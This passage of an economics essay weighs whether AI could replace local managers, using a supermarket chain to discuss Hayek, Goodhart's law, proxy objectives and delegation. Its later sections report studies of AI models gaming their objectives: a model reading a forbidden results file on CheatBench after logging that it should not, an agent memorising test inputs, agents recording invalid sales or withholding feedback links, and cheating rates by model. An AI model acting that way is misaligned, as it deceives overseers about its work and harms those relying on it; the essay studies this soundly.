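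The inference that fewer deciders means fewer observers is fair when the choice is between one planner and thousands of firms. It is weaker for a company that can run a copy of a model for each of its shops. A chain with four hundred shops could have four hundred copies looking for problems and reporting them to one office, so it could have fewer deciders without having fewer observers. However, copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, unlike four hundred managers.

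Most of this argument would fail if models were far more capable, but somebody or something on the spot would still have to record the facts.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Hayek raised a further difficulty in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture. He compared business competition to a sporting event or an examination, which would be absurd to hold if everyone knew the winner in advance. Economic theory often starts from a given list of scarce goods. Hayek objected that people have to find out through competition which things are goods and how scarce or valuable they are. If he is right, a planner can't collect these facts from local people, even with better recording, because they don't know them yet either.

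He admitted that this makes the benefits of competition hard to measure. If the facts aren't known beforehand, nobody can say what share of them competition has found. He thought the only possible test was to compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't.

The economist Israel Kirzner held that knowing the facts is not enough. In a story of his that the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother has tried everything to soothe a teething child when a travelling salesman offers her a colourful toy for five dollars. The toy delights the child, but the mother then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but wasn't alert to what she could do with them. On this view, a planner who gathered every fact in the economy would still lack that alertness.

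The story of the mother and her baby is less persuasive than it used to be. Someone who gave a current language model a list of what was in the kitchen, and asked for ways to distract a baby, would get plenty of suggestions. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, grant that AI can plan new combinations of inputs and identify possible profits, but only relative to the goals its programmers gave it. The mother had a clear goal, and Kirzner's point is stronger in cases where nobody has yet thought to ask the question.

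The Cosmos Institute's other example is the Walkman, which Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched in 1979 against the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed. That seems right about surveys, but Morita also had evidence of what people did. He had noticed them taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. A model with good data on behaviour might have suggested the same product. With or without such a model, Morita could not have known that the Walkman would sell until Sony put it in the shops.

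The Walkman is also an odd example to use against central decisions, because a man at the top of a large company overruled everyone below him. And people remember it because it succeeded. Gmeiner and Harper cite estimates that around 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and official figures that only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 survived five years. They think markets do better than planners because losses soon close bad ventures, not because entrepreneurs usually guess right.

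*On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) concludes that advances in computation cannot replace this competitive process of discovery. *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood) objects that economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek infer too much from their philosophical picture of the market, and that new technology affects whether planning is feasible. Much of this disagreement depends on whether a machine could make the discoveries itself.

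### Can a model discover by experiment?

Felin and Holweg (2024) think that AI is largely backward-looking and imitative. They argue that people, by contrast, can form a causal theory and then run experiments to create data that did not exist before. Their example is heavier-than-air flight.

But a model need not depend on past data. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, producing its own data. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 essay by Thinking Machines, a company sympathetic to Hayek, points out that frontier models are now solving long-standing mathematical problems on their own. It treats chess and mathematics as special cases, however, because in both, people can state the goal exactly, the goal doesn't change, and there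 are no hidden facts. A shop has neither a fixed, exact goal nor all the facts in view, and it can learn whether customers want something new only by offering it to them.

A chain of shops can run experiments, in some respects better than any of its managers can. Suppose it wants to know whether a new sandwich display raises sales, and each shop's daily sales vary randomly by about fifteen sandwiches. Over 25 days, chance will typically move one shop's average by about three sandwiches (15 divided by the square root of 25), so its manager could easily miss a gain of two. If a hundred shops try the display for 25 days, and their sales vary independently, chance moves the overall average by only about 0.3. Software could assign the displays at random, analyse the results and choose the next trial.

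Fernández-Villaverde accepts that companies experiment all the time, but argues that some experiments are impractical or wrong. Amazon can change the recommendations on its home page at very little cost, whereas an airline that kept changing its rules for upgrades would drive its customers away. Some trials would be unethical, especially in health and education. Others would change the whole economy. A coffee shop that moves its fizzy drinks closer to the till has almost no effect on national prices or diets, but a government that told every shop to do this would affect both. A central bank can't vary its interest rate at random as an experiment. Learning by experiment is therefore much easier for a supermarket chain than for a national planner.

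Martinelli argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that planning would still lack entrepreneurs. He distinguishes reactive agents, which work out how to reach a given goal, from proactive ones, which generate new goals. Entrepreneurs are proactive, and he holds that neither AI nor a planning body can replace them. Much of his argument depends on what counts as a new goal. If software with the goal of raising profit started selling umbrellas at the station door, one could call that a new goal or just a means to the old one.

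Gmeiner and Harper have a more practical worry, that officials might stop a new venture before anyone knew whether it worked. A planning system needs some way of detecting departures from the plan, and a new venture would look like one. Similarly, the manager of a chain shop might need permission from head office to try selling hot soup. If she owned the shop, she could try it without asking, and at worst she would lose her own money.

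A far more capable model would have better ideas and design better trials, but somebody would still have to run the trials. The claim that people create some knowledge only by acting therefore still holds. This doesn't show that whoever acts must be local, or even human. There is still a good case for letting many parties try things without each other's permission.

### Knowledge that people have reason to misreport

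The person on the spot may also be unwilling to share what she knows. Suppose the chain has one pallet of bottled water left before a hot weekend. It would add £90 to profit at the shop opposite the station and £120 at a shop beside a park. Head office wants to send it wherever it will earn more, so it asks both managers how much it would add. Each manager's bonus depends on her own shop's profit and she faces no penalty for exaggerating, so the station manager says £200. If the park manager is honest, the water goes to the wrong shop and the chain makes £30 less than it could have. If the park manager exaggerates too, head office learns nothing from either of them.

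Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if each person does best for herself by reporting the truth, and mechanism design is the study of how to find such rules. One such rule here gives the pallet to the manager who reports the higher value and charges her shop's accounts whatever the other manager reported. If the station manager now says £200, her shop pays £120 for water worth £90 and is £30 worse off than if she had been honest. If the water is instead worth £150 to her and she says so, her shop gets it for £120 and gains £30. Exaggerating wouldn't change the charge, and reporting less than £120 would lose her the water. Her report affects whether she gets the pallet but not the price, so she has no reason to lie, whatever the other manager says.

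The rule also deals with part of the problem of tacit knowledge. The manager doesn't have to explain why the water is worth £90 to her shop, any more than a buyer in a market has to explain a bid. But the rule works only if she cares about her shop's accounts, including the charge, and if her report has no later consequences. If she mainly dreads complaints about empty shelves, she will still ask for too much. If head office uses a report of £150 this summer to raise her sales target next summer, she will have a reason to understate the water's value. The rule also gives her little reason to find out something that would mainly help other shops.

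Fernández-Villaverde sees such problems in his own economics department at the University of Pennsylvania. Each year about 32 members of staff say which courses they would like to teach, and somebody uses a spreadsheet to work out the best timetable in a couple of hours. The hard part is getting honest requests. He might not much mind teaching a large class on a new subject, and the students might benefit. But nobody would pay him extra for it, so he asks for a small class on an old subject. The department could ask each person to name a price for teaching each course, but if he thought his colleagues disliked large classes, he would name a high price for teaching one. He might even mislead his colleagues about his tastes from the day he was hired.

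He concedes that some rule might produce honest requests, but expects it to be extremely complicated and of little use for anything larger. No rule about requests would let the department observe how much effort he puts into preparing a course, or give him much reason to develop a new one.

Fernández-Villaverde thinks that markets handle these problems better than anything else, though he admits that his department has too few people for a real market. Leaving the choice to the professor wouldn't help either, because he would pick the small class on the old subject. Misreporting is a reason to doubt what a centre learns from local people, but not a reason to think they would use their knowledge well if left alone.

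He also says that machine learning cannot address any of this, however good the algorithm or plentiful the data. That goes too far, because nobody has to report a fact that a till or a sensor records. A model could also learn how much each manager tends to exaggerate by comparing her past requests with her later sales.

However, people will respond to being measured. Gmeiner and Harper believe AI seriously undermines Mises's and Hayek's older arguments, but they still expect false information to be a serious problem for a planned economy. Local officials and managers would have their own aims, and manipulating the data would be one of the few ways left to get ahead. Gmeiner and Harper compare this to drivers who put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use a lane reserved for shared cars.

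Of the four arguments, this one holds up best against a far more capable model. Such a model would be better at catching lies, but the manager could use a similar one to write a more convincing request. Sensors can reduce how much head office has to ask, but for the rest it depends on people whose interests differ from its own, including experts who suspect they are training their replacement.

### Events that nobody can predict

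The remaining argument is that a centre with honest reports and excellent software could still be unable to predict what will happen. In a 1964 essay, Hayek wrote that in a sufficiently complex system it is impossible to explain past events or predict the next ones. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he said that economists can get quantitative data about only some aspects of the events they want to explain. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* finds that his work also describes a second problem, that even with all the data, the theory may be too incomplete to explain events fully. Hayek thought economists could still predict general patterns. For example, an economist can predict that a shortage of tin will make users economise without being able to say which factory will close.

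In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this argument to AI. He argues that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, or in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data rather than to randomness. A huge number of factors contribute to such outcomes, and people influence one another in ways that are hard to foresee. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might succeed. So his argument is mostly about what is practical, whereas Hayek's sounds more like a claim about what is possible.

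Many business decisions don't need that kind of prediction. Suppose a thousand commuters pass the station shop each morning and each has a one-in-ten chance of buying a sandwich. Nobody can predict what a particular commuter will do, but if they decide independently, the shop will sell about 80 to 120 sandwiches on nineteen days out of twenty, and it can use a model to plan for that. The calculation fails when people copy one another. If a video makes one sandwich fashionable, individual choices no longer average out, and sales may triple or collapse. Sunstein's examples all involve this kind of copying, unlike most ordinary grocery orders.

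Sunstein accepts that a far more capable model with more data would narrow the range of uncertainty in many cases, though probably not in all of them. Even where outcomes remain unpredictable, that doesn't favour the person on the spot, since Sunstein says no human being could have predicted these outcomes either. He also thinks algorithms often predict better than people where there is good data and human bias gets in the way. At a talk that Harvard Law School reported, he gave the example of judges deciding on bail. Unpredictability is a better argument for being able to change course quickly and for not relying on a single forecast, whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

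### Who would hold the knowledge

All four arguments assume that markets keep information spread out. Daron Acemoglu questioned this in a 2023 Project Syndicate article. He accepts much of Hayek's argument, including the emphasis on adapting to change and creating new information, and he doubts that AI could do all the data collection and computation that markets do. Even if it could, he would object to the concentration of power. He writes that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people starved.

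Acemoglu's greater concern is with market economies themselves. The companies he saw leading AI development, Google and Microsoft, are in the business of centralising information, and large language models may by their nature require a high degree of centralisation. A large share of humanity could get its information from the same model. He still thinks decentralisation is desirable, but he concludes that preserving it may now require regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed. His concern applies even if all four arguments are sound, because a company could collect enough knowledge to dominate a market without collecting enough to run an economy well.

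Thinking Machines also worries about a few companies shaping everyone's AI, but proposes a technical remedy. It wants each organisation to train models on its own knowledge and keep adapting them as that knowledge changes. The company sells customisable models and acknowledges this commercial interest in its essay. It says that a laboratory offering one model to everybody gains by absorbing what makes each customer distinct, whereas Thinking Machines gains when customers use their distinctive strengths.

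This would spread knowledge among organisations but not necessarily within them. A supermarket chain that trained a model on its managers' orders would no longer depend on an AI company's standard model, but the chain could still take ordering decisions away from the woman opposite the station.

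## The case that the objective is the binding limit

Suppose all the arguments about missing knowledge are wrong, and the supermarket chain's software has data on the sports day and the failing chiller and can predict what each commuter will want for lunch. It could still order too few sandwiches, because its objective is recorded daily profit, which leaves out the loss of commuters to the rival shop. Even a perfect forecast of who will leave wouldn't change the order. On this view, the objective is the binding limit because it would hold a central system back even without the other limits.

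The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose original observation was about monetary policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen because the measure contains random error or because it leaves something out. More data can reduce the error but doesn't add what the measure leaves out.

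### Picking the highest score

Suppose head office wants a new sandwich, and its software predicts the weekly profit of a hundred recipes. Each prediction *m* is the recipe's true profit θ plus an error ε. If θ and ε are independent and normally distributed (they follow the bell curve), and the errors average zero, then the expected true profit of a recipe with score *m* is

E[θ | *m*] = μ + ρ²(*m* − μ), where ρ² = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²).

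Here μ is the average profit of all the recipes, and σ_θ and σ_ε are the standard deviations of true profit and of the error. ρ² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between recipes. The expected profit is μ plus ρ² times the score's lead over μ.

Suppose true profits have a standard deviation of £30 and the errors have a standard deviation of £40, so that ρ² is 900/2,500, or 0.36. The highest-scoring of a hundred recipes will typically score about £125 above the average but earn only £45 above it, because the other £80 is luck. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI benchmark scores, and adds that the winning score grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*) when the number of candidates, *N*, is large. If the software considers 10,000 recipes, the winner scores about £193 above the average and earns about £69 above it.

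The wider search therefore increases head office's disappointment, but it also finds a better sandwich. Halving the error to £20 would help nearly as much, since the recipe chosen from only a hundred would then earn about £63 above the average.

Rare, very large errors change this. Suppose that one recipe in a thousand has a misplaced decimal point in its costs and looks extremely profitable. A list of a hundred recipes has about a one-in-ten chance of including such a mistake. A list of 10,000 will include about ten, one of which will rank first. That recipe is no better than an average one, so the wider search loses almost all of the gain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that errors are independent of true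 values. They find the same kind of result when extremes of both are rare, but they also construct a case with frequent extreme errors in which over-optimisation occurs.

Checking average accuracy could miss all this, because the chain acts only on the few highest-scoring recipes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that the proxy's accuracy among the best answers is what matters in training language models.

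### Neglecting what the score leaves out

Suppose a shop has one unit of money to divide between promotions, *x*, which raise recorded sales, and upkeep, *y*, which doesn't. Together they are worth √*x* + √*y* to the chain. The square roots mean each extra pound spent on either does less good than the one before. The best division is half and half, which gives 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. Software that is rewarded only for *x* will spend everything on promotions, which reduces the total to 1.00.

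| Promotions (*x*) | Upkeep (*y*) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the shop used to spend too little on promotions, the software at first improves results. A trial that raised promotions from 0.10 of the budget to 0.75 would rightly be judged a success. Nearly two-thirds of the fall from 1.41 to 1.00 comes from moving the last tenth of the budget into promotions, so the software does little damage unless it optimises thoroughly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but later the model reaches unfamiliar outputs where superficial features dominate the score.

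### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources constrain how much of everything there can be at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy towards its highest reachable value. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because at any higher level the robot could still give up a little more of that attribute to gain more of one in the proxy.

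Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how much the person loses. It requires that, for any level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. Diminishing returns within a fixed budget will often satisfy this condition. When it holds, then for any *u*, however low, and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person with no more than *u* if any one of the omitted attributes has a low enough floor. They also show that this result is not guaranteed without compactness.

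The assumption about the floor makes the loss unbounded. In the shop example, upkeep can't fall below zero, so the total never falls below 1.00. But suppose the software can also borrow against the building to pay for promotions, and each unit borrowed counts as a unit of *y* below zero and costs the chain one unit of value. The total is then √*x* + *y*. When the software has borrowed 3 units, it spends 4 on promotions and the total is 2 − 3, or −1. When it has borrowed 99, the total is 10 − 99, or −89. If the bank stops lending at 3 units, the total can't fall below −1.

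Most shops have a bank like that, or an owner who would close them. The theorem is more alarming for things that can get much worse before anything stops them, such as a population's health. It also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, so more of one always leaves less room for the others. This rules out cases where improving one attribute helps another. If customers avoid dirty shops, for example, software that maximises only sales can still increase them by paying for some cleaning.

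Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing anything that its proxy omits. Every increase in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but somebody has to identify what to protect, and the proxy was incomplete because nobody could list everything. The other is for the person to revise the proxy regularly, each time picking the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use and letting the robot improve them for a while.

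For revision to work, the robot must not waste resources or obstruct the person, and it must change the world slowly relative to how fast people react. Suppose a manager starts the software at *x* = 0.10 and checks again when *x* reaches 0.60. The total is then about 1.41, and she can tell the software to spend more on upkeep. If she doesn't check until *x* is 0.99, the shop is already worse off than when she started. In the model, combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible state.

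A newer argument holds that knowledge can add to the danger of a wrong objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two systems that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, and the other understands its environment perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal. The random system achieves little and does little harm. For example, a coding agent acting at random for an electricity company would struggle to get even one software change accepted. An extremely capable agent with the wrong goal could rearrange the grid in ways nobody wanted.

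Marklund and colleagues assume that nearly all the outcomes such an agent might aim for are far worse than the present. From this, they prove that a fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe unless it contains an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The proof concerns an agent that finds the best possible plan for its objective, and software that orders sandwiches is far less capable than that. But the proof shows that better information can make a bad objective more dangerous.

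### How employees fill the gaps

Employers had this problem with people before they had it with software. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides her attention among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. A stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear writing. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may let quality slip or take poor care of the machines. Employers should therefore weaken the reward for a task they can measure when they can't measure the tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if good measures of output are available.

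This may explain why a franchise owner often has strong incentives while the manager of an identical company-owned shop receives a salary. The franchisee owns the future value of the business, so she has a reason to protect it as well as to make sales now.

A salaried manager will usually do a decent job without a bonus for each part of it, but ordering software needs an objective to place sensible orders. Although software has no exact equivalent of a salary, engineers can limit how strongly it optimises its objective, for instance by capping how much an order may differ from the previous day's.

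Employees also understand much that their instructions leave out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract, like those between the café managers and their headquarters. For example, a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The people who write contracts can't think of everything, and some of what they do think of would cost too much to write down or be impossible to verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI objectives are incomplete for much the same reasons, so we should expect them to be routinely wrong.

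Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her path, she walks round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, and that a court or a neighbour would think the contract obviously covered vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Adding a rule against breaking vases would not be enough, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people need at once. Breaking the vase might then be right, unless the patients regard it as sacred. They conclude that an AI system needs some way to consult the norms around it, as the worker does.

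The ordering software can't do this. It won't hold back the care home's twelve loaves if doing so lowers its score, whereas the manager will because she knows who is coming for them. A language model has learned a great deal about norms from text, but its instructions are still incomplete. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy version of what the user has in mind, without the requirements that seemed too obvious to mention or the options the user had already rejected. For example, if the chain tells a language model to cut waste by a tenth, the chain probably doesn't want empty shelves on Saturday but may not say so.

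Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee acting on it either. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built CheatBench, a set of hard tasks that each contain a hidden ready-made answer. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, Anthropic's model Opus failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's results. It wrote in its log that it should not look at or copy them, and a second later it read the file. People sometimes do the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating.

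### Does greater capability help?

A more capable model may understand better what people meant, but it may also find more ways to get a high score without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

Developers typically train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a "reward model", which is itself trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In a controlled experiment in 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. They could then measure both the true reward, given by the gold model, and the proxy, given by the reward model trained to predict the gold model's preferences. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the true reward rose with the square root of the distance and then fell.

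Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to this picture. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted distance from the original model, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. In their experiments a model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The formula fitted closely, explaining 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

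The best *K* therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. A smaller *K* wastes information, and a larger one risks raising only the proxy. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns to data. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. This is a favourable case, because the gold model's comparisons reflected exactly the reward the researchers wanted to raise. Real customers' choices may not reflect everything that matters to them or to others.

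Earlier studies of model size have had mixed results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews findings that larger reward models lead to higher true reward, and that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. But it also cites work in which more capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

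Coding agents show why the answer depends on the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming jobs, from a small data parser to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately but not a second set of tests that combined the same features. Every model could pass almost all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, but it never disappeared. The gap grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably close it.

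One agent clearly gamed the tests by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Other gaps may arise without gaming, because a weak model may pass the simple tests legitimately and then be unable to make the parts work together. The result for stronger models is therefore partly a finding about skill.

The type of training seems to have a clearer effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, some close to ordinary commercial work. In one, a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another, a customer-service agent can protect its rating by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. The paper compared four pairs of models in which developers had made the second from the first by reinforcement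 learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The second model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. Part of the increase may be due to skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Explicitly telling models not to exploit a loophole reduced the behaviour but didn't end it.

Çağatan (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also found that training directly on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden safety score. The models already had a way to get some reward, and they converged on it before discovering safer strategies.

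A system's opportunity to exploit its objective also matters. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model hacked its reward in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function. METR notes that the second set was also harder.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that all the models it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as capability rose. It thinks the details of training largely determine the rate. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures for each model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 models that use software tools, and the security company Gray Swan has tested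 newer ones. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's lowest rates, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports its highest.

| Test | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
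| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |

The rates depend heavily on the test. CheatBench made the answer accessible to the models and did not explicitly forbid them to use it, which may help explain why even its best performer used it about half the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between different models. It cites two models from one family: DeepSeek-V3, which exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, and R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which did so in 13.9 per cent.

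So greater capability doesn't reliably shrink or widen the gap. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat at low rates on Gray Swan's test suite, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating while making models more capable. But a low rate can still mean frequent cheating when many agents are in use. If four hundred shops each used an agent that had one chance a day to cheat and took it 0.8 per cent of the time, about three shops would be affected every day. AISI adds that a more capable model could do more damage each time and be harder to catch.

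These tests mostly measure whether a model will exploit a flawed check. The lost commuters are a different problem, because software can neglect them while following every rule. The theory is clearer here and predicts that a better optimiser widens the gap unless somebody also improves the objective, or the system can work out what the objective omits and has an incentive to act on it.

### People have wrong objectives too

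The main reply is that the people whom software would replace have the same problems. A factory owner who seeks profit has no reason to count the harm from smoke that drifts over the neighbours' washing. Economists call such harm an externality, because it falls on people outside the transaction. Employees have private aims as well. A loan officer may turn down applicants he dislikes, and a mechanic paid per repair may recommend repairs that a car doesn't need.

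Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat markets as aligning people's interests perfectly only under ideal conditions. These include perfect competition and a market for everything people value, even effects on third parties. They add that any rule for combining people's wishes requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so the result will always conflict with some people's values.

The reply is sound, and the software has one advantage here because an engineer can read its objective and change it in an afternoon. Nobody can inspect the shop manager's dread of complaints so directly, and an instruction from head office probably won't remove it.

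Defenders of local decisions can answer that the important difference is who can correct a mistake and how quickly. Suppose a flawed objective costs each of the four hundred shops £10 a day. If head office takes a year to notice, the chain loses £1.46 million. One manager with an equally bad habit loses £3,650 in that time, and her shop's results may stand out from the others. When every shop follows the same objective, head office can't make that comparison unless it deliberately runs some shops differently.

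This argument is weaker if the managers all make the same mistake. If they all order too much because they dread complaints, the chain loses the same £1.46 million and has to change four hundred managers' habits instead of one program. Centralisation makes an error easier to correct once someone recognises it, but it can make the error harder to recognise.

A wrong objective is hard to recognise because the people it harms often don't appear in the figures that head office watches. An American health-care algorithm, for example, used past spending as a proxy for medical need. In a competitive market, customers can shop elsewhere even if head office doesn't understand what is wrong, and a rival can profit by serving them better. Their departure may eventually show up as lower sales, although by then it may be too late to win them back. People who live beside the loading bay and never buy a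 sandwich can't take their business elsewhere. They need a regulator or a court, whether a manager or a program places the orders.

The manager of the shop opposite the station can see commuters find an empty shelf and walk out. She can suspect that the orders are too small without knowing what each commuter is worth to the shop over ten years. Her suspicion is useful only if she can change the order herself or reach somebody who can change the objective.

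## The case for dividing authority between model and local decision-maker

Whether the manager should be able to change the order depends on how often her changes would improve it. The economics of delegation has no general answer to such questions, because the right to decide should go to whichever party makes smaller errors on the decision at hand. A chain might let software order the milk, let the manager order cold drinks on sports days, and have them share the decision on sandwiches.

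### Comparing two sets of errors

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that each shop has a best order of sandwiches for each day, and that a wrong order costs the square of its distance from the best one, measured in crates. An order that is two crates out is then four times as bad as an order that is one crate out. The best order varies with local circumstances, and *S* is the variance of that local variation. The model picks up a share *k* of it from its data and misses the rest, which costs (1 − *k*)*S* on average. Three other errors add to the model's loss:

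- *M*, its ordinary prediction error,
- *D*, the square of the distance by which a wrong objective shifts the order, and
- *T*, drift, the error caused by distribution shift.

The manager's loss is *B*, the square of her habitual over-ordering, plus *L*, her other errors. The model should place the order if

(1 − *k*)*S* + *M* + *D* + *T* < *B* + *L*.

The terms add up this way only if the errors are independent and, apart from the constant shifts behind *D* and *B*, average zero. Suppose the objective makes every order one crate too small and a change in conditions makes it another crate too small. The order is then two crates too small and costs 4, although *D* and *T* add up to only 2.

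Let *S* be 4, *M* 0.5, *B* 1 and *L* 3, so that the manager's loss is 4.

| *k* | *D* | *T* | Model's loss | Manager's loss | Better decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 | Model |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | Manager |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 4.9 | 4 | Manager |

In the first row, the model does better than the manager even though it lacks half of the local information, because she makes larger errors. A modest change in conditions reverses the result. In the last row, the model has almost all the local information, but its objective makes the order wrong by two crates instead of one. Its loss would be 4.5 even if *k* were 1.

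The sum leaves out gains from coordination, such as sending the last pallet of water to the right shop, which would count in the model's favour. It also treats *D* as fixed, but a wrong objective can do more damage the harder the software optimises it. The terms are also hard to estimate before dividing up decisions. The chain can learn much about *M* and *L* from past orders, but it can't measure *D* without knowing the right objective, and it won't know *T* until conditions have changed.

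### Who really decides

The manager's errors also depend on how much effort she puts into finding things out, which depends on whether she has the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A manager can have real authority without formal authority. Head office may have the right to overrule her, but if it knows much less than she does and wants roughly the same things, it does best to approve whatever she proposes.

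In a simplified version of their model, a shop needs a new local supplier, and the best one is worth *V* to the chain. Head office finds out which supplier that is with probability *h*. The manager learns about the suppliers with probability *s*, and her favourite is worth a fraction *a* of *V* to the chain on average. Some suppliers are so bad that nobody picks one at random. If head office keeps the right to decide, it makes its own choice when it is informed and otherwise approves hers, so the expected value is

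*V* × [*h* + (1 − *h*)*sa*].

If the manager has the right, she takes her favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts head office's suggestion, which gives

*V* × [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*h*].

If *V* is £100, *h* and *s* are both 0.5, and *a* is 0.8, keeping the decision is worth £70 and delegating it is worth £65. Delegating is worth less because the chain gets a worse choice whenever head office and the manager are both informed. But a manager has less reason to investigate if head office may overrule them. If having the right to decide raises *s* to 0.9, delegating is worth £77.

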